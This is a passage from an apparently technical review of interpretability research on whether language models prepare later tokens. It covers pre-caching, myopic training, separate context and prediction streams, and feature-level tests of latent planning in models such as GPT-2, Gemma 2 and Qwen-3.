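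The researchers trained two-layer models both ways. The table gives the models' errors divided by p. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.01, the chance that none of the next ten answers needs a particular sine is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The ordinary model still learned to compute the sines, while the myopic model did only slightly better than always answering zero.

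Linear probes confirmed where the ordinary model computes the sines. After the first layer, the probes could recover sin(10x_n) at position n but no earlier sines. After the second, they could also recover the sines from the previous ten positions. The probes can't have computed the sines themselves, because a linear probe can use only linear relations and the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰.

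This is a clear case of pre-caching, but the stored number is a retrospective code. It depends only on x_n, which the model has already read, and would be the same whatever answer came next. Pre-caching therefore doesn't require the model to represent its future output. In the couplet, a model could pre-cache the sound of "fright" without having chosen "night".

Wu and colleagues found a related effect when they trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. The zeros are easy to predict, so a model could use those positions to work on the answer. For pairs of five-digit numbers, padding each number to ten digits instead of five reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%, while the ordinary model's accuracy rose to 99%.

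### The gap in GPT-2 and Pythia

The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. As a baseline, they trained the same architecture with the keys and values from all earlier positions set to zero.

| Training | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
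| Next-token only, with hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap was 0.12, meaning the ordinary model gave the correct token about 13% more probability on a typical prediction. Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit of context didn't require preparation. The local myopia bonus was only 0.02, so the ordinary model gave up very little accuracy on the next token. The myopic model was better near the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

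Wu and colleagues then tested eight Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They started from checkpoints that had already gone through ordinary training and trained them further, with or without the block. The measured gap could therefore be too small, if a myopic model kept some pre-cached features from its earlier training, or too large, if it needed more time to adjust.

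*How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same trend from informal experiments on models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training reduced performance minimally in the smallest model and more in larger ones, but the essay gives no figures and says the experiments should not be treated as strong evidence.

The Pythia results date from 2024, and even the largest of those models is tiny by current standards. Measuring the gap directly in a much larger model would mean training it a second time. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, provide indirect evidence. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed before the answer. Earlier work had found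 no such gain in models released before 2024.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Dots raised its accuracy on chains of simple equations from 31% to 61%. When the researchers replaced the keys and values stored at the dots with those from a similar problem, the answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the other problem's answer. The next token after a dot is usually another dot, so this computation helps only with later tokens. This doesn't show that training put the computation there for later use, since it could also be a by-product of using the same weights at every position.

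### Features learned at one position and computed at another

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that training develops for one position may also run at others. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls this circuit sharing. In the couplet, retrieving the sound of "fright" at "the" helps predict the next word, "night". Training might strengthen the weights that retrieve the sound there, and those weights might then retrieve it at the line break too, even if no later position uses that copy.

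Rofin and colleagues choose one hidden state, at a particular layer and position, and divide the gradient according to the route it takes:

- The direct part passes through that state from the loss on the very next token.
- The pre-cached part passes through it from the losses on later tokens.
- The shared part doesn't pass through it at all, but changes weights that the model also uses to compute it.

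The direct, pre-cached and shared parts add up to the whole gradient. To calculate them, the researchers recompute the gradient while treating the chosen state as a constant. This leaves only the shared part. The rest is direct or pre-cached, depending on which loss it came from.

Myopic training prevents pre-caching but not circuit sharing. A small myopia gap may therefore mean that many features help with both the current prediction and later ones, as in the breadcrumbs explanation, or that features useful at some positions also appear at others. Rofin and colleagues used one set of weights for the first part of each text and another for the rest to remove circuit sharing as well.

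They tried both restrictions on a task where the model reads ten random letters and must then output the letter that most often followed A. In the natural solution, the first layer marks each letter that comes right after an A, and the second layer finds the most common marked letter. The marks are useless while the model is still reading random letters. Models trained without either restriction got the first output right 99% of the time, and models with only separate weights got it right 100% of the time. Myopic models got it right 76% of the time, with or without separate weights. When the task was just to find the most common letter, which needs no marks, an ordinary myopic model was right every time.

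### Adding up influence over a training run

The gradient at a single step reveals little about where a finished feature came from, so Rofin and colleagues add up contributions over the whole of training. They first train a model and fit a linear probe, which gives a direction w for the feature. They then train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far the current state r is from the finished state r* along that direction:

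R = ½ (w · r − w · r*)²

They also calculate how much each part of the gradient reduces R at that step. Suppose the probe reads 0 at the start and 4 at the end, so R falls from 8 to 0. If the direct part accounts for 1 of that fall, the pre-cached part for 5 and the shared part for 2, the feature arose mainly through pre-caching. A negative number would mean that the corresponding part of the gradient pushed the feature away from its final form. The totals are approximate because the method treats each step as small enough for these effects to add up.

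### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

In Othello, players place discs on a board, and each move can flip some of the opponent's discs. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of moves alone and found that probes can recover the board position from the hidden states. Some of this information is useless for the next prediction, because many discs could change colour without changing which moves are legal.

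Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer model on about five million random games. They called an occupied square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. Probes read the useful squares more accurately at every layer, but also did better than chance on the useless ones. The table gives 95% intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient.

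| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part has no detectable influence on the useless squares, as expected. Pre-caching has a small positive influence, but circuit sharing seems to matter more. A disc that is irrelevant now may determine which moves are legal in another position, and the same weights track it in both. Someone who found a useless square represented in the hidden state might conclude that the model was preparing for a later move, even though much of the training signal that created the feature came from circuit sharing.

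The numbers come from a single trained model, so the intervals don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The numbers also cover only the 16 central squares and every fourth move, and the detailed results were noisy.

The same study trained small four-layer models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76, compared with 0.12 for the much larger GPT-2. Model size is not the only thing that affects this gap, because the two studies also used different texts and blocked the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues let the weights that produce keys and values learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after the model has computed the keys and values of earlier tokens, which also prevents that learning and may have made their myopic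 models worse.

Most of the grammatical features that Rofin and colleagues examined, such as whether a word is a noun, came mainly from the direct part of the gradient, and probes decoded them about as well from myopic models as from ordinary ones. The exception was how far into the original story a passage came, which pre-caching influenced more than direct learning did in the two middle layers.

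### Look-ahead and pre-caching in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model is usually too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance between pre-caching and direct learning from the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They set each feature to zero at a token where it was highly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

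Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next-token prediction)

A high Q means the feature acts mostly on later tokens. Among the 14,565 features with enough effect to analyse, those with very high or very low Q were more often related to code or other formal structure. The feature with the highest Q responds to terms in class and method definitions, which can constrain a program for many lines.

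Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains look-ahead. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from Gemma's hidden states, and checked which features the maps relied on. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, the maps should rely most on features with a high Q. Reliance and Q were negatively correlated at every distance, so the features that helped most in predicting later tokens tended to be less pre-cached. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

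It does suggest that most of what a linear probe detects about later tokens comes from features that are also useful now. But Q is a ratio, so a high Q doesn't mean that a feature matters much to later tokens. Suppose that removing one feature changes the next prediction by 0.001 and later ones by 0.1, while removing another changes both by 1. The first has a Q of 100 and the second a Q of 1, although the second matters ten times as much to later tokens. The linear maps would probably give more weight to the second, and this alone could produce a negative correlation. The maps were also trained on general text, so they would give little weight to a feature that matters only at the end of a rhyming line.

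Q also describes only a feature's effects near the end of training. Rofin and colleagues point out that it can't show what shaped the feature earlier in training.

### What the origin of a feature proves

A model may use a feature for something other than what training first shaped it for. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B that has no effect in that model on backtracking, which means abandoning one line of reasoning and trying another. Adding the same direction to the hidden states of a reasoning model trained from Llama-3.1-8B made that model backtrack.

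A model could build a plan from breadcrumbs. It might represent "night" at the line break using features that training shaped entirely for predicting the next token, then use them to steer the middle of the line towards that word. This would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, which concerns what a representation does in the finished model. Conversely, the stored sines are clearly a product of pre-caching, but they aren't a plan.

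The myopia gap is even weaker evidence about any particular output. It is defined for an architecture and a dataset, and Wu and colleagues caution against concluding much about a specific model from a small gap. It is also an average over all tokens. If one token in a thousand completes a rhyme, and preparation lowers the loss on that token by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.002, so a model could prepare every rhyme it writes even if the gap is close to zero.

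The gaps reported here also come from models that learned only from existing text. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models, rewards a model for the outcome of text it wrote. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, a reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* pointed out that each token such a model writes becomes part of its input and can affect the result. Training can then reward the model for writing a word because of what that word makes possible later. Myopic training on fixed text doesn't measure this incentive.

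## Models built with separate streams for context and prediction

A researcher can build a model with two hidden states for every token, one for later positions to attend to and one for predicting the next token. Monea and colleagues did this in July 2026 to test their state-prediction separation hypothesis. It holds that storing context and predicting the next token compete when one vector has to do both, so a model that separates them should predict text better.

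### A second slot for every token

The design adds an artificial "predict" token after each real one. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the real tokens and ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the added ones, the model processes the sequence

x₁, ρ₁, x₂, ρ₂, x₃, ρ₃, …

Every predict token starts from the same learned list of numbers and has the same position number as the real token before it. Both kinds of token go through the same layers with the same weights, but they can attend to slightly different things:

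- The slot for x_i can attend to every real token up to and including x_i, and to the predict slots of the previous 64 positions.
- The slot for ρ_i can attend to all of those and also to itself.

The model predicts next-token probabilities only at the predict tokens, and training measures the loss only there. The model keeps the keys and values of real tokens for the rest of the text, but discards those of a predict token once it is more than 64 positions back. The real tokens therefore form a lasting context stream and the predict tokens a short-lived prediction stream.

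In the couplet, the predict slot after the line break produces "and". The slot for the line break never has to produce that word, and it remains available however long the poem becomes. But the separation is incomplete. The second line ends well within 64 tokens of the line break, so if the model had already selected "night" in the predict slot that produced "and", later positions could still attend to that choice.

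### How much the separation itself contributes

The added slots nearly double the computation to process a text, and the extra computation alone could improve predictions. Monea and colleagues therefore trained two controls with the same added slots. The extra-memory model never discards the predict slots' keys and values, so it stores twice as much. The delayed-state model keeps the predict slots and discards the real tokens after 64 positions. Its predict slots both make the predictions and store the context, so it has the extra computation without separating the two roles.

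All models trained on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The table gives their average loss per token on new text.

| Parameters | Ordinary transformer | Extra memory | Delayed state | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.073 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.610 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.495 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
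| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.411 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated model had the lowest loss at every size, and its lead over the ordinary transformer grew with size, from 0.042 to 0.068. Monea and colleagues expect this lead to keep growing in larger models. But the delayed-state model's lead over the ordinary transformer grew just as much, and the separated model stayed about 0.02 ahead of the delayed-state model at every size. The growth therefore seems to come from the extra computation, while the separation itself seems to lower loss by a steady 0.02, which makes the correct token about 2% more probable.

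Most of these results come from one training run per model, but at 131 million parameters, three shorter runs of each model confirmed the lead over both controls. The size of the effect, 0.02, is also plausible, because Wu and colleagues' local myopia bonus, the accuracy a model loses on the next token to help predict later ones, was the same in a model of similar size. The two experiments used different texts and designs, so the exact match may be a coincidence.

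To see whether the streams specialise, Monea and colleagues compared the gradient each slot receives from later losses with the gradient it receives from the present loss. The ratio of later to present gradient was higher in the context stream than in an ordinary transformer, at every distance up to 512 tokens, and lower in the prediction stream. The design made this result likely, because training applies no loss at the context slots and later positions soon lose access to the predict slots.

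A test on the trained models is more informative. Limiting the stored context to the last 64 tokens raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated model as in the delayed-state model. The separated model therefore relies more on context it stored over 64 tokens earlier.

### Towers with their own weights

Because both streams in this design use the same weights, it is hard to tell which parts of the network serve which purpose. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, November 2026) gave each stream its own stack of layers, called a tower. The prediction tower attends to the context tower, but nothing passes back, and prediction positions can't attend to each other. Each prediction layer reads the context layer at the same depth in the Two-tower model, and the top context layer in the Sequential model.

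Kim first looked at how the towers copy from earlier text. Attention in each layer is divided among several heads, which can attend to different things. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and each name is one token. At the first "Lovelace", a previous-token head can store the fact that "Ada" came just before. At the second "Ada", another head can use that record to attend back to "Lovelace" and make it more probable as the next token.

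The two kinds of attention head were largely split between the towers. The strongest previous-token heads in the context towers put 71% to 89% of their attention on the preceding token, compared with 17% to 39% for the strongest in the prediction towers. The heads that search for matches were stronger on average in the prediction towers, although the context towers had some too.

Kim then switched off the three strongest previous-token heads in each context tower. This raised the loss on tokens that the model could have copied in this way by 0.095 to 0.202, whereas switching off heads that attended little to the preceding token raised it by at most 0.020. The loss rose 1.9 to 3 times as much on these copyable tokens as on tokens in general. Only the larger Sequential model passed every test in stricter comparisons with randomly chosen heads and with heads that had similar attention patterns.

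Switching off the three strongest previous-token heads in an ordinary transformer raised the same loss by 0.300. So the ordinary model also depends on this kind of record, but separate towers make it easier to locate. The streams are less separate when they share weights. In Monea and colleagues' design, according to Kim, the context slots look up the preceding token mainly at its predict slot, so the context stream takes in information from the prediction stream.

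Separate towers also improved predictions without extra computation. With the same number of parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary, Sequential's loss was 0.042 to 0.079 lower than the ordinary transformer's at four sizes. Only part of this improvement supports the idea that the two purposes compete. At 92 million parameters, where the difference was 0.064, Kim also trained a version whose upper layers read the fully processed context but continue the same hidden state instead of starting a fresh one. That version's loss was 0.039 lower than the ordinary transformer's, so much of the gain seems to come from reading fully processed context.

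### Reading the previous and next token at each layer

Kim trained linear probes at every layer to predict the previous token and the next token. A loss of 2 means a probe typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 5 means about 0.7%. The table gives the losses at the top layer of each stream.

| Model | Stream | Previous token | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | single | 3.98 | 3.69 |
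| Shared weights | context | 2.70 | 5.35 |
| | prediction | 4.29 | 3.61 |
| Two-tower | context | 2.93 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| | prediction | 4.35 | 3.52 |
| Sequential | context | 2.03 | 4.8 to 5.1 |
| | prediction | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Guess from current token alone | none | 5.24 | 5.24 |

Probes can recover the previous token from the context streams through the last layer, but they predict the next token from those streams only slightly better than a guess based on the current token alone. In the prediction streams, the previous token becomes harder to recover in the later layers as the next token becomes easier to predict. In Sequential's prediction stream, for example, the probe's loss on the previous token rises from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

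An ordinary transformer switches from recording context to predicting much more abruptly. Its previous-token loss is still 2.16 at layer 10 of 12, but reaches 3.98 at layer 12. The architecture helps explain this, because attention in layer 12 uses the output of layer 11, and no position attends to the output of layer 12. That final output is used only to predict the next token, so keeping a record of the past there does not reduce the training loss. The same reasoning may explain why Future Lens read later tokens best from GPT-J's middle layers. The last layer of an ordinary model is an unreliable place to look for preparation of later tokens.

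Even with this handover, an ordinary model can begin to predict in its early layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained linear maps to read the coming prediction from each layer of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Even in the early layers, the maps' top guess matched the model's final top token at about a fifth of positions. Applying the model's own output layer directly to the hidden states recovered almost nothing until the final phase, when the model converts its prediction into the form the output layer uses. This phase took nearly the same number of layers in deep and shallow models.

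A probe's failure to recover the previous token is also weak evidence that a model has lost information about earlier tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, probed every layer of two Llama models. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes stopped recovering the previous and current tokens within the first few layers, which did not happen at most other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name, which is still a record of what it read. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a token may continue to influence hidden states even as linear probes get worse at identifying it.

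The context stream can score poorly on the next token and still contain the relevant information. In Kim's models, the prediction tower draws only on the current token and the context tower. The larger Sequential model still reaches a loss of 2.70, so everything it uses from the earlier text must have come through the context tower. The probe fails because the information is not yet in a form the probe can use.

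### Cheaper versions

*Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) took the shared-weight design further by having the predict slots produce no keys or values. This closes the 64-token route by which an earlier predict slot could influence later ones. In a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.896 to 2.867, and training took 1.57 times as long. Training the model normally for the first 42.5% of the run and then separating the streams cut the training time to 1.33 times and kept 94% of the gain. An ordinary model's stored context apparently needs little adjustment before a separate stream can use it.

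The version that adds the least training time, 9%, partly undoes the separation. In each layer, it runs the feed-forward network, which processes each position on its own, once on a blend of the two streams and adds the result to both. The prediction stream can therefore alter the context stream again. When Kim trained a small model with this shared network, the strongest previous-token head was in the prediction stream, and no head in either stream specialised strongly in finding matches. This version may therefore be less useful to someone trying to interpret the model.

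In *Decode-Branch Transformers*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026) also add a branch that reads stored context without writing to it. But their main path is a complete language model whose own next-token predictions get at least half the weight in the final probabilities, so its hidden states still both record context and prepare predictions.

### Where a plan could be

Kim's towers limit where a plan could be. Once the model has written "and" after the line break, only the word itself remains of the prediction tower's work in choosing it. A representation of "night" in that tower could have helped to choose "and", but no later position can attend to it. If the model carries a choice of "night" forward from the line break, it must do so in the context tower.

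A model could also plan without carrying its choice of rhyme forward from one word to the next. At each word of the second line, the prediction tower could work out a rhyme for "fright" again and choose the next word to lead towards it. It might arrive at "night" every time, while the context tower held only a record of the words so far. Failing to find a planned rhyme in the context tower would therefore not rule out planning.

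The context stream records the past and barely predicts the next token, but it could also hold preparation for later tokens. An early guess at the coming rhyme could help with later predictions just as the sound of "fright" would. If the stream held the guess "night" at the line break, it might still be useless for predicting the next word, "and". Kim's next-token probes could not distinguish that stream from one that held only "fright", and none of the other probes tested for later tokens. The pre-cached sines in Wu and colleagues' artificial task would also belong in the context stream.

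A model that separates storage from next-token prediction can still store memories and plans together. Its context tower could hold both a retrospective code for "fright" and a prospective code for "night", and a researcher would still need a dissociation to tell them apart.

Separate towers make some interventions cleaner. An experimenter could change the line break's context state for later positions only, without changing the prediction of "and", whereas Hanna and Ameisen's swap in the animal stories also forced the next word. In an ordinary transformer, an experimenter could do much the same by replacing only the keys and values that later positions use. But at every layer except the last, a representation of "night" in an ordinary model's hidden state could be used to predict the next word, later words or both.

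## Features that stand for a word to come

In an ordinary model, a representation of "night" shares the hidden state with everything else the model represents at that position. Swapping in a state from another run changes all of these representations at once, as it did when Hanna and Ameisen retested the story animals. To change only the coming word, a researcher must first find the part of the state that stands for it.

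### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state has to represent far more things than it has numbers, so a single number in it often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the hidden state x as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

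The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few entries of z active, and the language model doesn't change. Each entry of z is a feature. Its column of W_enc holds the pattern that activates it, and its row of W_dec holds what it adds to the rebuilt state.

A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward network from that network's input, so its features describe a step of the computation. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, have 163,840 features per layer. To remove a feature, the researchers set its entry in z to zero, which gives a new list z′, and add (z′ − z) W_dec to the network's output.

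They also traced feature circuits, graphs that show which features raise the activity of which others on one input. To build a circuit, they replaced each feed-forward network with its transcoder, plus an error term for what the transcoder misses, and froze the attention weights and the scaling of each state at their values from the original run. Every feature's activity is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they could calculate each direct effect exactly. But the circuit leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing where the model attends.

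### What switches a feature on and what it promotes

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but such a name can mislead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates in sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when boosted. The feature apparently promotes the word "war" where a phrase such as "trade war" or "bidding war" would fit.

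Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate both descriptions directly from the weights:

input alignment = w_enc W_Eᵀ

output alignment = FinalNorm(w_dec) W_U

Here w_enc is the feature's column of the encoder and w_dec is its row of the decoder. W_E contains the embedding of every token, and W_U turns the top layer's hidden state into a score for every token. FinalNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before using W_U. Both calculations give one score per token in the vocabulary. Reading "accountant" tends to switch on a feature that has a high input alignment with that word, while a feature that has a high output alignment with it directly makes the model more likely to write it.

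Suppose that states have two numbers and are not rescaled, and that "tourism" has the vector (1, 0) and "Malibu" has (0, 1) for both reading and writing. A feature with w_enc = (2, 0) and w_dec = (0, 3) has an input alignment of 2 with "tourism" and 0 with "Malibu". Its output alignment is 0 with "tourism" and 3 with "Malibu", so it responds to "tourism" and promotes "Malibu".

Some features affect the model's later computation without aligning with any token. Liu and Deng identified features that should affect where the next layer attends, and removed them one at a time. Removing those that affect a position's query, the vector used to determine where it attends, changed attention at least 43 times as much, at the median, as removing comparable features.

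A feature can stand for a later word only if it is active before the model is ready to write that word. Having an output description isn't enough, because any feature that helps choose the next token has one, including the feature for "war".

### How often the two descriptions disagree

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent study 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers. For each feature, the agent described the input that activates it and the output it promotes. It tested the first description on sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, and the second against the tokens that became more likely when it boosted the feature. Both descriptions passed for 215 features. For 29.3% of these, the two descriptions expressed the same idea. For 63.7%, they expressed different but related ideas, such as tourism and the names of destinations.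 For the remaining 7.0%, they had no evident connection. One such feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

The distinction between "same" and "related" is not sharp. A feature that responds to building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as the same, while one that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" counts as related. Two researchers who independently labelled 40 features agreed on only 70% of them, so the share of features whose inputs and promoted words disagree is a rough figure.

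Descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature still carry some information about the feature's effects. In a test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, an AI judge was given a description and had to pick which of three sets of texts came from boosting the described feature, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. For features of Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, the judge was right 49% of the time with these descriptions and 56% with descriptions based on output alignment.

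Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the balance shifts with depth. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens with the highest output alignment for each. A feature's input score is the share of its most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers boosted the feature strongly after the neutral words "In my experience," and calculated

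P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the rank of the best-placed token on the list, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in P.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between scored low on both. For example, a layer-8 feature with "primary" at the top of its token list had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Boosting it strongly after "She saw a" made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and boosting it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The first feature behaves like a record of a word that just appeared and the second like preparation for a word about to come, although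 their token lists are equally clear.

Token lists can mislead partly because of the model's architecture. Liu and Deng found that in Gemma 2, output alignment with a coherent group of tokens is most common in the early and late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is almost absent in the early layers and rises to more than half of all features in the last one, while input alignment falls and nearly vanishes after the first third of the network. Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read and write tokens, so an early feature that recognises "primary" also appears to promote it, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables. A token list from an early Gemma layer is therefore weak evidence that a feature prepares a word, and a researcher needs to intervene on the feature to find out whether it does.

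### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that make the later word fit (backward planning). Interventions on features can test both. The planned word must be at least two tokens away, which excludes the next token because any language model has to represent that token in order to write it.

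In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a feature for Austin at "Texas" could meet the forward condition but would almost certainly fail the backward one, because "is" suits any capital. This could change if the word in between depended on the answer. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". A representation of "accountant" active at "is" could therefore meet both conditions.

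A representation of a word to come also helps predict the very next token, so even a myopically trained model could learn it. In a model with separate streams, the representation could serve this purpose entirely within the prediction stream.

### Planning in code generation

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use criteria that a program can largely check by itself. The first, future-token encoding, requires the later token to be among those with the highest output alignment for the feature. The second, precursor influence, requires three things to happen when the researchers subtract the feature at an earlier position and let the model continue:

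- the next token changes
- at least one token between the next token and the later one changes
- the later token disappears from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it encodes the later token but affects the output only just before the model writes that token, it counts as improvisation. The researchers leave a case undecided if the later token is already in the prompt or if the intervention makes the output nonsensical.

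"Austin" fails this test too, because "is" would not change. But the two definitions give different results in other cases. Nainani and colleagues accept any change in the words between, while Hanna and Ameisen require the original words to suit the planned one. An intervention that only sends the text in a new direction could therefore pass Nainani and colleagues' test but fail Hanna and Ameisen's. But "an accountant" could never meet a strict reading of precursor influence, because there is no token between "an" and "accountant" to change. A plan for "night" that brought "dawn" into the middle of the line without affecting its first word would also fail if the researcher tested it only at the line break.

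Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token prompt has more than 40 million combinations of feature and position, and testing them all would be far too slow. Nainani and colleagues first find the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that account for most of the model's next-token prediction. They keep those that encode a later token, group the ones that encode the same token at the same layer and position, and suppress each group as a whole.

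They applied this to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B solves. The method labelled 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the model had to form the largest number from a list of digits. It wrote "digits" and then called a sorting function. Just before "digits", a feature in layer 17 was already promoting "sort". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed the tests. The choice of "digits" thus seems to have depended on the "sort" that was to follow.

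Another case is much less convincing. The model had to compute tetrahedral numbers, and its formula included the factor (n+2). Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for this "2" back to a layer-0 feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes right after the standard opening "Write a function to", before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers. The model attends only to earlier tokens, so its state at "find" would be the same whatever it was asked to find. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a faulty method, but the feature can't have encoded a choice of formula for this problem.

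The base version of the model, before instruction training, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems only about 1.3% of the time, but the planning problems may simply be harder. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had features promoting both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote a wrong formula. With the minus-sign features suppressed, it wrote the correct one. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves how the model selects plans but does not create its ability to plan.

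### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's agreement tasks make the backward condition easier to check, because grammar determines which earlier word suits the planned one. For the main task, they collected descriptions of 108 professions and 350 objects, and put one completed example before each one to show the model what to do. Of the 458 answers, 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers report recall, which is how often the model writes a given word when that word is needed.

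A second task uses subtraction. For example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". The 360 examples cover every positive difference between two numbers from 1 to 9, for ten kinds of animal, so 80 of them have the answer 1. All the models did well on the more common words, "a" and "are". The table shows recall of the rarer words.

| Qwen-3 model, parameters | "an" | "is" |
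|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | none | very low |
| 4 billion | partial | just below chance |
| 8 billion | partial, higher | perfect |
| 14 billion | above 80% | perfect |

When given "are" where "is" was correct, the smaller models often still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did much worse, because they tended to give a number that fitted the verb.

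### Removing and boosting the coming word

In the 14-billion-parameter model's circuit for the accountant example, features for accountants are active at "is". They increase the activation of features that promote the word "accountant" or its beginning, and those in turn increase the activation of features that promote "an". To find planning features in every example, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of their ten most activating texts.

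The researchers then tested whether these features affect the article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting the planning features to zero lowered the probability of "an". When a model had chosen wrongly, raising the features to five times their usual activity sharply increased the probability of "an". This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often fail at the task. Neither intervention had much effect when the answer needed "a".

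This asymmetry makes sense if "a" is the default, because the model will usually write "a" whether it represents "bookkeeper" or no upcoming noun at all. The intervention evidence for planning therefore comes mainly from the 23% of examples in which the model has to depart from this default.

As a control, the researchers intervened on the same number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Removing these occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them didn't help, so the improvement doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. A stricter control would check that boosting features for a specific wrong word, such as "bookkeeper", does not make "an" more likely.

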